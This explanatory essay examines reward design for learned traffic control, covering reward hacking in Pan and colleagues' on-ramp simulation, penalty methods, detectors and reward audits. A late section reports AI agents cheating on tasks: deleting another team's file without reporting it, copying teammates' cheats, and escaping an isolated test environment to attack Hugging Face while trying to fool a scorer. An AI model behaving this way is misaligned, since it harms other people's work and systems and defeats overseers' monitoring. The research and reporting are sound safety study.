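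### Pedestrians and buses in the reward

*Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) reviews 44 studies, only two of which include pedestrians or other travelers outside private vehicles in the reward. Leaving these travelers out is also the main flaw of grading roads by delay per vehicle.

Simulations suggest that rewards can account for other travelers without slowing down drivers. *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports waits up to 67% shorter for pedestrians and up to 39% shorter for vehicles than under a fixed timetable. The agent changed the lights more than five times as often as the timetable did, and it learned to coordinate neighboring crosswalks so that cars stopped less. In Nabizada's master's thesis, *Implementation of An Urban Traffic Signal Control Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2025),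 the reward penalized queues and gave buses extra weight. Average delay was lower for every mode of travel than under a fixed timetable.

A few people can still wait a long time even when the average wait falls. *DeCoR* (2026), which plans crosswalks as well as signal timing, bases its reward on the longest wait multiplied by the queue length, the same reward that did best in heavy Ingolstadt traffic. A penalty that grew in proportion to the wait reduced the longest wait by about 22% for vehicles but only 1% for pedestrians. A penalty that grew exponentially reduced it by 32% for vehicles and 18% for pedestrians.

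### Learned control on real streets

Most of this research has stayed in simulators, but some has been applied to real traffic. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues report that their work has since gone into use in Greater Manchester. In *Traffic-R1*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to control signals. They first rewarded it for matching the choices of human traffic experts, and then for keeping queues and waits short in a simulator. They kept the first reward simple to prevent reward hacking. The model now controls signals that more than 55,000 drivers pass each day. Average queues have fallen by more than 5%, and the model has halved the human operators' work.

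That gain is much smaller than the 30% or 40% common in simulations, though a small percentage can be worth a lot on busy roads. Drivers on a real network can also change their routes and habits, which simulators with fixed trip lists leave out.

Cities are installing other AI signal systems, but it is unclear from the available descriptions whether these use reinforcement learning. In San Anselmo, California, a controller runs traffic simulations up to ten times a second and picks the best of the permitted timings. It reduced time spent in traffic at Marin County's busiest intersection by about 30%, according to US DOT's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026). The system tracks pedestrians, cyclists and buses, but the published time savings are for drivers.

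In Beijing's Haidian district, AI signals at 13 junctions raised average speed by about 21%, according to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026). Chaoyang district has AI signals at 62 junctions. Delay at its main junctions fell by more than 15% on average and stops on its main roads by about 25%, according to Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026). Off-peak drivers who go the length of Chaoyang Road and back now stop seven or eight times instead of 18 or 19. The Chaoyang report also gives no figures for side streets, pedestrians or buses, so it is unclear whether people crossing Chaoyang Road now wait longer.

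## The blocked on-ramp: how stronger optimization breaks a correlated proxy

Average speed is a sensible reward as long as cars drive roughly the way people do. In the highway simulation that Pan and colleagues used, small neural networks trained on this reward learned to merge into traffic, while larger ones learned to block the on-ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues later prevented this failure by penalizing the agent for straying too far from ordinary driving. Their method achieved most of the possible improvement in commute times, but it tends to preserve whatever is wrong with ordinary driving.

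### How the merge simulation works

The simulated road is a straight stretch of highway with an on-ramp. Most of the cars follow a standard formula for human driving, the Intelligent Driver Model, which makes them go as fast as they can and slow down when the car ahead is too close. The agent controls the acceleration of the few remaining cars. For each one, it receives the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind.

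Pan and colleagues trained networks of many sizes to maximize average speed, then measured how well each did on the true objective, a short average commute.

The small networks had the ramp car merge, which slowed the highway cars slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped the ramp car instead. Average speed rose because the highway cars greatly outnumber those on the ramp, but the average commute got much longer because anyone in the stopped car, or stuck behind it, never arrived.

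### Why average speed rises while trips get longer

Suppose eleven cars each have one kilometer to go. If the ramp car merges, all eleven travel at 25 meters per second. If it stops, the other ten travel at 30. The stopped car never finishes its trip, so suppose the simulation ends after 270 seconds and records 270 seconds as that car's travel time.

| | Average speed | Average trip | Median trip |
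|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp car merges | 25 m/s | 40 s | 40 s |
| Ramp car stops | 27.3 m/s | 55 s | 33 s |

Ten cars save about 7 seconds each, and one loses 230 seconds. With a later cutoff, the average trip would be even longer, but average speed would stay at 27.3.

The two measures treat a stopped car very differently. For n cars with speeds vᵢ and a distance D to travel,

average speed = (1/n) Σ vᵢ

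average trip = (D/n) Σ 1/vᵢ.

When every car goes at the same speed, the average trip time is D divided by the average speed, so raising the average speed always shortens the average trip. When speeds differ, raising the average speed may not shorten the average trip. A car that slows to a stop lowers the sum of speeds by at most its own 25 meters per second, but its term in the sum of trip times grows without limit.

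Holding the ramp car for 30 seconds until a gap opened could still be a good idea, because the average trip time would fall if the other ten cars kept their higher speed. The average rises only when the ramp car loses more than 67 seconds, the total the others save. An agent rewarded for average speed has no reason to stop holding the car at that point.

A careless evaluation could miss the problem by leaving out unfinished trips, as SUMO's output does. The average trip would then be 33 seconds, and the blocked ramp would look like an improvement on both measures.

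### Larger networks and finer control

Pan and colleagues tested four faulty rewards in traffic. With three of them, the true reward fell suddenly once the neural networks passed a certain size.

| Fault in the reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden change? |
|---|---|---|
| Too small a penalty on acceleration | No | No |
| Too small a penalty on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
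| Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |

Their other five rewards were for managing a pandemic, dosing insulin and playing an Atari game. Five of the nine rewards did harm, and four of those involved a sudden change in behavior. With the fifth, the insulin reward, larger networks did worse without any abrupt shift.

Pan and colleagues call the sudden changes phase transitions. In the merge task, the networks switched from merging to a distinct strategy, blocking the ramp. A team that tested only small networks would have seen cars merging and had little reason to expect a larger network to block the ramp.

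A traffic agent can also become more powerful by controlling its cars more precisely. Pan and colleagues varied this precision by rounding each acceleration to the nearest multiple of some step. With smaller steps, an agent of the same size earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward. Designers who watched only the training reward would not have noticed the decline.

The count of five out of nine also depends on what the researchers varied. In the Atari game, one reward penalized jerky movement too lightly. Pan and colleagues list it as harmless, apparently because larger networks did not do worse on it. But when they trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

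### Detecting a bad policy from its actions

A city may be able to measure commute times only occasionally, so Pan and colleagues looked for ways to spot a bad policy without knowing its true reward. They started with a trusted policy, a fairly small network whose results were acceptable but not the best. They ran a suspect policy and checked every ten steps how differently the trusted policy would have acted in the same situation. A detector combined these differences into one score, and a higher score meant the policy was more suspicious.

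To test the detectors, one of the researchers labeled policies as acceptable or problematic based on their true reward, and left out the unclear cases. The table shows how often each detector gave a problematic policy a higher score than an acceptable one. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time. Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger are standard measures of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

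| Task and fault | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 81% | 81% | 76% |
| Merge, speed measured too narrowly | 75% | 75% | 57% |
| Merge, average speed | 53% | 55% | 71% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 89% | 89% | 74% |
| Pandemic, political cost omitted | 45% | 60% | 88% |

The average-speed reward had 7 problematic policies and 16 acceptable ones, which makes 112 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy. The first detector ranked 59 of these pairs correctly, barely better than chance. The third ranked 80 correctly. It uses the gap between the largest and smallest differences in a run, so it may be better at catching a policy that drives normally most of the time but does something unusual at a few moments.

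Each detector fell below 60% on at least one task, so designers who don't know what is wrong with their reward cannot tell which detector to trust. The percentages are also rough because there were so few policies.

These were simple first attempts, and Pan and colleagues expected later detectors to do better. They also warned about using a detector in training. If an agent loses reward whenever the detector flags it, the detector becomes another proxy, because training will favor any behavior that the detector misses.

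### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Laidlaw and colleagues tried to prevent reward hacking instead of detecting it afterward. They needed a way to measure how far a policy has moved from ordinary behavior, and they used its occupancy measure. This is the share of its time that a policy spends in each situation taking each action, with earlier moments counting for more:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a).

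Here s is a state, a is an action, t is the time step and γ is the discount factor. Multiplying by 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The expected return, scaled in the same way, is then an average of the rewards weighted by these shares:

J(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a).

An agent can therefore raise its return only by spending more time in states where the reward is high. If the reward is average speed, those states include being parked on the ramp while the highway flows freely.

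To compare a new policy with the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ (μ − μ₀)² / μ₀,

where μ₀ is the occupancy measure of the base policy. It is zero if the two policies spend their time identically. Suppose some situation takes up 10% of the time under human driving and 40% under the new policy, and everything else shrinks in proportion. The divergence is then 1. If the share rises to 70%, the divergence is 4.

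Rare situations add much more to the divergence. Going from 1% to 50% gives about 24, and doing something that human drivers never do makes it infinite.

### A guarantee that shrinks with distance

Laidlaw and colleagues calculate r, the correlation between a proxy and the true reward under the base policy, as

r = E₀[((P − P₀)/σₚ) × ((R − R₀)/σᵣ)],

where P is the proxy reward and R the true reward. P₀ and R₀ are their averages under the base policy, σₚ and σᵣ are their standard deviations, and E₀ is an average over the situations and actions of the base policy.

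Their main theorem limits how badly the proxy can mislead. Let ΔP be the new policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations, and ΔR the same for the true reward. Then

ΔR ≥ (1/r) × [ΔP − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder that doesn't. Under the base policy, the remainder has variance 1 − r². Moving a distance χ² from the base policy can change the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that has to come from the true reward.

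Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the agent raises the proxy by one standard deviation. Since √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, the guarantee is (1 − 0.6√χ²)/0.8.

| Divergence from base policy | Guaranteed change in true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.50 |
| 2 | +0.19 |
| 2.78 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.25 |
| 25 | −2.50 |

At a divergence of 1, the true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. By 2.78, improvement is no longer guaranteed, and at 4 the new policy could be worse than the old one by up to a quarter of a standard deviation. These are worst cases, so a policy with a negative number in the table may still be an improvement.

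Moving far from the base policy is risky when it raises the proxy only a little. At a divergence of 4, an agent could raise the proxy by at most two standard deviations, and if it does, the true reward must rise by at least one.

The guaranteed improvement is much smaller when the correlation is weak. If r is 0.3, raising the proxy by one standard deviation at a divergence of 1 guarantees an improvement of only about 0.15.

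The theorem suggests training the agent to

maximize J(π, P) − λ√χ², with λ = σₚ√(1 − r²).

The penalty is a form of regularization, which means discouraging extreme solutions during training. If the agent can raise the penalized proxy reward above its value for the base policy, the true reward must rise too. That isn't always possible. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where a better policy exists but the guaranteed improvement never exceeds zero.

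The formula also requires the correlation, which designers cannot calculate exactly without the true reward. For traffic, they could estimate it from a sample of ordinary trips with known travel times.

### Penalizing situations as well as actions

Developers who train chatbots on human feedback already use a similar penalty, which applies when the model's probabilities for its next action differ from those of an earlier version. For a chatbot that gives a single reply to each prompt, comparing these probabilities is equivalent to comparing occupancy measures.

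In driving, however, small differences in action can add up. Suppose a human driver on a ramp has a 0.01% chance of stopping for good each second, and an agent has a 0.5% chance. The two act alike in almost every second. But after 270 seconds, the chance that the car has stopped is about 3% for the human driver and 74% for the agent.

A penalty on differences in action may be small here even though the outcomes are completely different. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no such penalty can guarantee an improvement in the true reward. Pan and colleagues' detectors also compare actions, which may help explain why two of the detectors did poorly on the blocked ramp.

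Laidlaw and colleagues also propose basing the penalty on the chi-squared divergence instead of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence that developers usually use. The KL divergence increases with the logarithm of how much more common a situation has become. If the agent makes a situation 1,000 times as common as it was under the base policy, that logarithm is about 7, while the corresponding term in the chi-squared divergence is 999. The chi-squared penalty therefore discourages extreme behavior much more strongly.

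Nobody can list every situation on a highway, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence with a second neural network. They train it to distinguish the agent's driving from that of the base policy, a network that imitates the Intelligent Driver Model. The easier the agent's driving is to distinguish, the more reward they subtract.

### Results in the merge simulation

Laidlaw and colleagues trained five agents with each method. The table gives the median true reward in thousands, where a number closer to zero means shorter commutes.

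| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Average speed, chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 |
| Average speed, chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Without a penalty, the agent scored 25 times as badly as ordinary driving. With the best penalty, it achieved 84% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward.

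The penalty on actions did nearly as well here, even though it has no guarantee. The difference was much larger in the insulin simulation, where the penalty on actions did slightly worse than the base policy (−74.8 against −72.6) and the penalty on situations and actions did much better (−47.6).

The method is also sensitive to the size of the penalty. The researchers tried several weights and reported the one with the best true reward, but designers usually could not do this outside a simulation.

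| Weight on the penalty, λ | True reward |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | −54.35 |
| 0.00002 | −1.35 |
| 0.00004 | −1.15 |
| 0.0001 | −1.38 |
| 0.0002 | −1.85 |

Half the best weight still gave a good median, but the results varied so widely that at least one of the five agents must have done terribly. With a quarter of the best weight, the typical agent did terribly. Too much weight was safer than too little, since five times the best weight still beat the base policy.

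The formula for λ errs in that safer direction. In this simulation the proxy's standard deviation was about 0.0002, so a correlation of 0.8 would give a weight of 0.00012. That is three times the best weight, but a weight of 0.0001 still cut the base policy's commute penalty by about 40%.

### Opposite correlations for the same proxy

Pan and colleagues report a negative correlation between average speed and the true reward in the merge task, while Laidlaw and colleagues report a positive one. The two groups measured the correlation in different traffic and over different lengths of time.

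Laidlaw and colleagues looked at individual moments of human-like driving. Human drivers all slow down in a jam and speed up when the road clears, so higher speeds go with shorter trips. In the earlier example, the average trip takes 50 seconds if all the cars move at 20 meters per second and 33 seconds if they move at 30.

Pan and colleagues instead ran each policy from training 30 times and compared the totals for whole runs. Suppose a trained agent merges in some runs and blocks the ramp in others. When it merges, the average speed is 25 meters per second and the average trip takes 40 seconds. When it blocks the ramp, the averages rise to 27.3 meters per second and 55 seconds, so higher speeds now go with longer trips.

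Both results can be correct, because the correlation between two rewards depends on the behavior that produced the data. In most of Pan and colleagues' other tests, the correlation was lower after training but still clearly positive, and some of the agents hacked their rewards anyway.

### The same drift in road building

Vehicle delay also made more sense as a measure in the conditions where engineers first used it. In a compact town with one crowded road, less delay probably meant people reached work and shops sooner. Decades of road building then helped spread homes and jobs apart, and induced travel filled many of the new lanes. Long drives on open freeways, which involve no delay, became common.

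In Laidlaw and colleagues' terms, situations that used to be rare became common in the region. The correlation between delay and good transport in the old town was weak evidence about the new suburbs.

The agent changed its own behavior over 250 rounds of training, while a region changes over decades as residents and developers respond to new roads. Nobody can calculate a metropolitan area's occupancy measure, so planners can't use the theorem to find a safe number of lane-miles. But they can still ask whether a project would create conditions unlike those in which they checked their measure, as a freeway through farmland would and an extra turning lane probably wouldn't.

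### What staying close to the past preserves

A policy that stays close to past behavior will also keep many of that behavior's faults. A highway department that had to stay close to its practice of the last 50 years would keep widening roads. A signal controller that has to stay close to the old timing will make pedestrians wait about as long as they do now.

The same thing happens in the merge simulation when the penalty is strong. With the KL penalty on actions, the score was −1.33 at the best weight and −2.15 at 20 times that weight, almost back to the base policy's −2.28.

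The penalty is especially large for new ideas. If a city has never had a bus lane, its first one would count as infinitely far from the base policy, however good it might be. Useful and harmful innovations get the same penalty if they are equally unfamiliar.

Designers can reduce this drawback by choosing a better base policy. A city might start from the timing at its safest and most efficient intersections instead of its average ones. If the base policy is close to the best and the theorem guarantees an improvement, the new policy must be close to the best as well. But choosing a good base policy takes some knowledge of the true objective, which the designers had trouble measuring.

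The method also doesn't determine what the true objective should be. In the insulin simulation, Pan and colleagues treated the cost to the patient as the true objective and health risk as the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues did the reverse. Giving a patient more insulin to reduce health risks could therefore count as reward hacking in the first study and as correct behavior in the second.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

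Greater capability sometimes helped in Pan and colleagues' experiments, so their results don't imply that every new generation of AI will exploit its rewards more than the last. In the Atari game, they rewarded agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. However, some agents found a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level, where it could earn the proxy reward without flying anywhere.

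Tests of current AI models also show that more capable models don't have to cheat more. The AI safety company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, using the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

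| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available, and it cheated least of the 20 that Gray Swan tested. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated less than Claude Opus 5. Small differences in the table could be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but chance cannot explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

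These results are compatible with the blocked-ramp example. Pan and colleagues changed the network's size and kept the reward the same, so they could isolate the effect of size. AI companies change the training data, rewards and safeguards between models, as well as capability. Gray Swan's comparison therefore shows that a highly capable model can have a low rate of cheating, but it cannot show what capability does on its own. Gray Swan also counts all forbidden shortcuts, including any that do too little harm to meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking.

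How often a model cheats also depends on its circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on six leading models, with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Both groups had the same capability, so capability cannot explain the difference.

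Capability may matter more for how much damage each cheat does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in every leading model it tested on cybersecurity tasks. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI warns that the consequences could grow even if the rate of cheating stays the same, because more capable models could find cheats that are more harmful and harder to detect.

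An incident in July 2026 shows how serious cheating can be. Faisal recounts that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer.

If cheats become harder to detect, measured rates of cheating will become less reliable. AISI uses another AI model to review each agent's reasoning and actions for rule-breaking. Because this monitor can miss cases, AISI treats its figures as lower bounds.

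## Checking a reward before and after it is used

Before any agent trains on a reward, designers can test it by hand by comparing its scores with people's judgments of particular trips. Once the agent is in use, designers also need a record of what they wanted from the reward, and outsiders need a way to demand changes. California's environmental reviews have offered such a procedure for decades, but for most of that time agencies used it to check projects carefully against the wrong measure.

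### Comparing the reward's ranking with people's

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks for a reward and applies them to 19 papers on training agents to drive, published between 2017 and 2020.

| Check | What the designer looks for |
|---|---|
| Shaping | Terms that reward a way of driving instead of a result |
| Preference order | Two trips that people and the reward rank in opposite orders |
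| Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same |
| Loopholes | Bad behavior in a trained agent that raises its score |
| Missing terms | Results people care about that the reward leaves out |
| Redundant terms | Two terms that count the same harm |
| Trial and error | Weights that somebody adjusted until one agent behaved well |
| Incomplete description | Unstated details, such as the discount factor or time limit |

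A reward that fails one of the first four checks has a flaw. Failing one of the last four is only a warning.

The preference check starts with two trips that nearly everyone would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could score both under nine of the rewards, and seven of those gave the crash the higher score. One of the seven was for a racing game, where a crash hurts nobody.

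Another of the seven came with CARLA, a driving simulator. As Knox and colleagues describe it, the agent earned one point for each meter of progress and lost 0.00002 points for wrecking the car, a loss it could make up by driving a fiftieth of a millimeter. On a one-kilometer trip, an agent that crashed halfway scored 501, while one that stayed parked scored 0.

The same check reveals the flaw in the average-speed reward from the merge simulation. A designer writes down one run in which the ramp car merges and another in which it never moves, works out the average speed in each, and finds that the second run scores higher even though it is worse. This takes a few minutes and doesn't require training a model.

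Other failures are harder to spot. If an agent earns reward for the share of the route it covers, it scores the same for always stopping halfway as for finishing half its trips and canceling the rest before departure. Most passengers would prefer the cancellations to being stranded on every trip.

### The crash risk a reward allows

Every driving reward implies some answer to the question of how much crash risk is worth taking to finish a trip. To find it, Knox and colleagues solve for the success rate p at which driving and staying put have the same expected return:

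G(stay) = p × G(finish) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

If the agent finishes more than this share of its trips, it earns more by driving.

One of the two rewards that passed the preference check was for crossing a junction. The agent lost 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, lost 10 points for a collision and gained 1 point for getting across. The time limit was 20 seconds, and Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds.

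| Outcome | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Gets across | 1 − 20 × 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Crashes halfway | −10 − 10 × 0.01 | −10.1 |
| Waits until time runs out | −100 × 0.01 | −1 |

Solving for p gives

p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835.

An agent trained on this reward scores higher by driving than by not driving, even if it crashes on 16% of its trips. At that rate, it completes about five crossings for each crash. Each crossing covers about 20 meters, so the reward favors driving even with a collision roughly every 110 meters.

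Under all nine rewards, a car that crashed as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver would still score higher by driving than by not driving. Under the strictest reward, this would be true even if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues roughly estimate those teenagers do.

A designer can also start with an acceptable collision rate and calculate the penalty it requires. To allow no more than one collision in 2,000 kilometers, or 100,000 crossings, the collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 points instead of 10. The time limit matters too. In some scenes the agent had 60 seconds, so it lost 3 points by waiting. With the other numbers unchanged, the reward would then favor driving even if a third of the trips ended in a crash. A designer who extended the limit just to give the agent more time would also have tripled the number of points it lost by waiting.

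During training, a very large penalty can teach an agent that still drives badly never to move, which prevents it from improving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent gets better. They suggest setting the true value by expressing every outcome in dollars. The US Department of Transportation already does this for deaths, with a value of $11.6 million per life in 2020.

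### Terms that reward a way of driving

Thirteen of the 19 papers used shaping, which is extra reward for behavior that usually helps, such as keeping to the center of the lane or passing other cars. Shaping gives an agent something to learn from before it completes a trip, but it can change which policy is best. One reward penalized every lane change, which discourages a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. The racing agent's designers reported that their car always tried to stay in the middle of the track, which kept it from taking the best line.

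A designer can find shaping by asking, for each term, whether anybody would care about it if the trip turned out equally well. People would still care about a collision, but hardly about the car's exact position in its lane.

Designers don't have to give up shaping altogether. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a bonus of the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

leaves the best policy unchanged. Here s and s′ are the situations before and after an action, and Φ is any score the designer gives to situations. Let Φ be minus the distance to the destination in kilometers, and γ be 1. The agent gains a point for each kilometer it drives toward the destination and loses a point for each kilometer it drives away, so circling the block earns nothing. If it gained points for progress and lost none for moving away, it could circle forever. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the shaped rewards in detail,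 and none of the eight papers separated the shaping from the true reward.

### A running record of the reward

Pencil-and-paper checks cannot show how a city will respond to an agent. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that designers keep updating while the system is in use. It records who runs the system, what they want it to achieve, whom it affects, how it works and how they tested it. It also includes a maintenance plan with a review schedule, a list of events that should trigger an extra review, and a log of every change and its reason.

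The report separates performance metrics, which are part of the reward, from oversight metrics, which designers watch but leave out of the reward. It also includes questions about known cases of reward hacking in the same field and whether people can contest the system's decisions.

The traffic example in Gilbert and colleagues' paper is hypothetical. Caltrans runs a learned controller at an exit from State Route 24 in the Oakland area. Automated cars that sign up receive advice on lanes and acceleration, with the aim of smoothing out stop-and-go traffic. At each step the reward is

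r = v* − |v* − v| − 0.1 Σ max(1 − hᵢ, 0).

Here v is the overall speed of traffic, v* is the target of 25 meters per second, and hᵢ is the gap in seconds between automated car i and the car ahead. A collision ends the simulated run, so the agent gets no reward for the time left.

Because the formula is published, an outsider can run the earlier checks on it. Below 25 meters per second, the first two parts add up to v, so the agent is mainly rewarded for average speed, the same reward that led to the blocked on-ramp. The penalty for short gaps is at least partly shaping, because the designers included it on the view that short gaps set off stop-and-go waves. If all gaps stay above one second, driving at 20 meters per second for half an hour and then crashing scores higher than driving safely at 9 meters per second for a full hour. A reader can also catch an arithmetic error in the report,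 which lists 1,800 steps of 0.2 seconds for a simulated hour instead of 18,000.

The oversight metrics include the number of vehicles that get through each hour and the longest time any vehicle spends in the area. The second would be a good way to detect a car parked on a ramp, because it would rise even while average speed was high.

The invented log covers the controller's first months on the road:

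| Date in 2021 | Entry |
|---|---|
| January 1 | The trial begins. Caltrans agrees to meet Oakland and Berkeley about every six weeks. |
| February 14 | Results are worse than in simulation, so the designers lengthen the simulated road from 500 to 800 meters. |
| April 1 | Caltrans reports that the controller behaves differently around diesel vehicles. Officials add diesel throughput and congestion to the oversight metrics. |
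| May 15 | Both diesel measures have dropped significantly at the exit. Officials make no other substantial changes. |
| June 12 | Residents complain about diesel vehicles on their streets. An emergency meeting sets up a task force. |

In May, officials saw one bad sign, fewer diesel vehicles getting through, and one good sign, less congestion. Nobody was taking measurements on the streets the vehicles had moved to. Officials made the connection only after residents complained, more than five months into the trial. The task force then had until the second regular meeting, roughly 12 weeks away, to recommend a fix.

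Gilbert and colleagues made these events up, so they are not evidence that the format works. The paper also includes reports on three real systems: Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, the film recommender MovieLens and DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero. Meta's designers helped with the BlenderBot report, but Meta had not said publicly how often it would retrain the chatbot, and the designers had not specified what would trigger a new review. As of January 2023, the log listed no changes to the chatbot. The MovieLens log covers 1997 to 2015, but Gilbert and colleagues compiled it afterward from a published history. They also set up a public collection for new reports. It is unclear how many developers have since kept a report for a system in use, or whether any road agency has.

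### Building a reward from imagined trips

Designers can also reverse the preference check by collecting the comparisons first and then building a reward to fit them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) do this in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* with a method called EARS. EARS requires no driving, even in simulation, which makes it useful where test runs are slow or dangerous.

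In the first stage, a language model plays both a stakeholder and a facilitator, who discuss the task and settle on a few measurable features, such as average speed and hard braking, with a likely range for each. In the second stage, the program makes up trips by picking a value for each feature at random. A labeler chooses the better of two trips, and the program searches for feature weights that fit all the labeler's choices. It then shows the labeler a pair of trips for which the remaining candidate weights give strongly conflicting rankings.

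For example, one imagined trip might average 25 meters per second with ten hard stops, and another 20 meters per second with two. If the labeler picks the slower trip, each hard stop must count for more than 0.625 meters per second of speed. If the labeler would accept two extra stops to gain the same 5 meters per second, each stop must count for less than 2.5 meters per second. The experiments used a thousand or more of these answers.

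Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on Pan and colleagues' highway simulation. They chose a target reward, had a language model describe it in words, and gave the description to another model that labeled the trips. They then scored how closely the resulting reward's ranking of 500 simulated trips matched the target's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For comparison, they asked a model to write a reward directly from the description.

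They used two kinds of description. The realistic kind resembled what a careful official might write, such as a request to keep traffic near its target speed without tailgating or jerky driving. For the fully informed kind, the model had seen the target's formula and stated the relative weight of each term.

| Target reward | Description | Model writes the reward | EARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, gaps and smoothness | Realistic | 0.27 | About 0 |
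| Speed, gaps and smoothness | Fully informed | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Average speed only | Realistic | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Average speed only | Fully informed | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Neither method came close to the mixed target, even when the description stated the exact trade-offs. Each score averages only three runs, so the differences among the low scores mean little. EARS was much more useful in the insulin simulation. With a realistic description of a target that put the patient's health first, it scored 0.85, compared with 0.27 for the directly written reward.

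The high scores for average speed show that EARS reproduced its target almost perfectly, including the target's main fault. Average speed is the proxy that led to the blocked on-ramp. The realistic description allows one car to wait on the ramp if this keeps the highway moving, but it also asks that everyone reach their destination faster and that no cars get stuck, which average speed does not guarantee.

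The 500 trips came from agents at various stages of training on the target reward. A high score, like a high correlation under a base policy, therefore doesn't show what an agent would do if it optimized the new reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train agents on the new rewards because of the computation required. They also haven't yet tried the method with human labelers, who may find it hard to compare trips that could never happen.

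### Environmental review as an audit

Gilbert and colleagues note that environmental review inspired algorithmic impact assessments, which governments can use to examine an automated system before they buy it. Environmental assessments had offered a way to regulate industries that had more expertise than the government.

Under California's law, an agency publishes a draft report on a project's expected effects, takes comments from the public and other agencies, and responds to them in a final report. Opponents can then sue. Each step gives people outside the agency a chance to find mistakes. The five highway reviews that Volker and co-authors examined mostly ignored induced travel unless the public raised it, so comments can change what a review covers.

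Outsiders can check much less when they cannot run the forecasting model or see the off-model adjustments. A learned controller's reward may fit on one line, but nobody can read the policy from its neural network's weights. If the designers release the controller and the simulator, though, outsiders can test the controller in thousands of situations, including ones the designers never tried.

The bigger weakness of environmental review was that it measured traffic impact by delay. Before SB 743, Californians could dispute an agency's traffic counts but had little hope of persuading it that delay was the wrong measure. An audit that doesn't question the objective can make a bad measure more accurate and harder to remove.

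#### Who can challenge the objective?

In the freeway example, the Oakland and Berkeley city departments can contest the controller's performance every six weeks, but the complaints came from around Emeryville, a neighboring city that was not part of the agreement. Oakland and Berkeley decide whether to ask for public comment, and Caltrans decides whether to include it in the report.

In an earlier and more ambitious white paper, Gilbert and colleagues called for third parties to be able to audit design choices and contest them in court. They also envisioned algorithm designers becoming more like civil engineers, with credentials that public authorities certify. Credentials could raise standards, but they would not guarantee a good objective, since trained engineers created the level of service measure.

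#### Keeping some measures out of the reward

Oversight metrics stop being independent if designers optimize them. Suppose Caltrans retrains the controller every six weeks and keeps whichever version scores best on the oversight metrics. Those metrics then become part of the objective, much as a detector of bad policies does when designers add it to the reward. To avoid this, an agency could withhold some oversight results from the team that tunes the controller.

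It also helps to watch two measures that can move in opposite directions. California requires companies testing automated cars to report how often the safety driver takes over or the system switches itself off. A company could report fewer takeovers by telling its drivers to intervene less, but it would probably have more collisions, which it also has to report.

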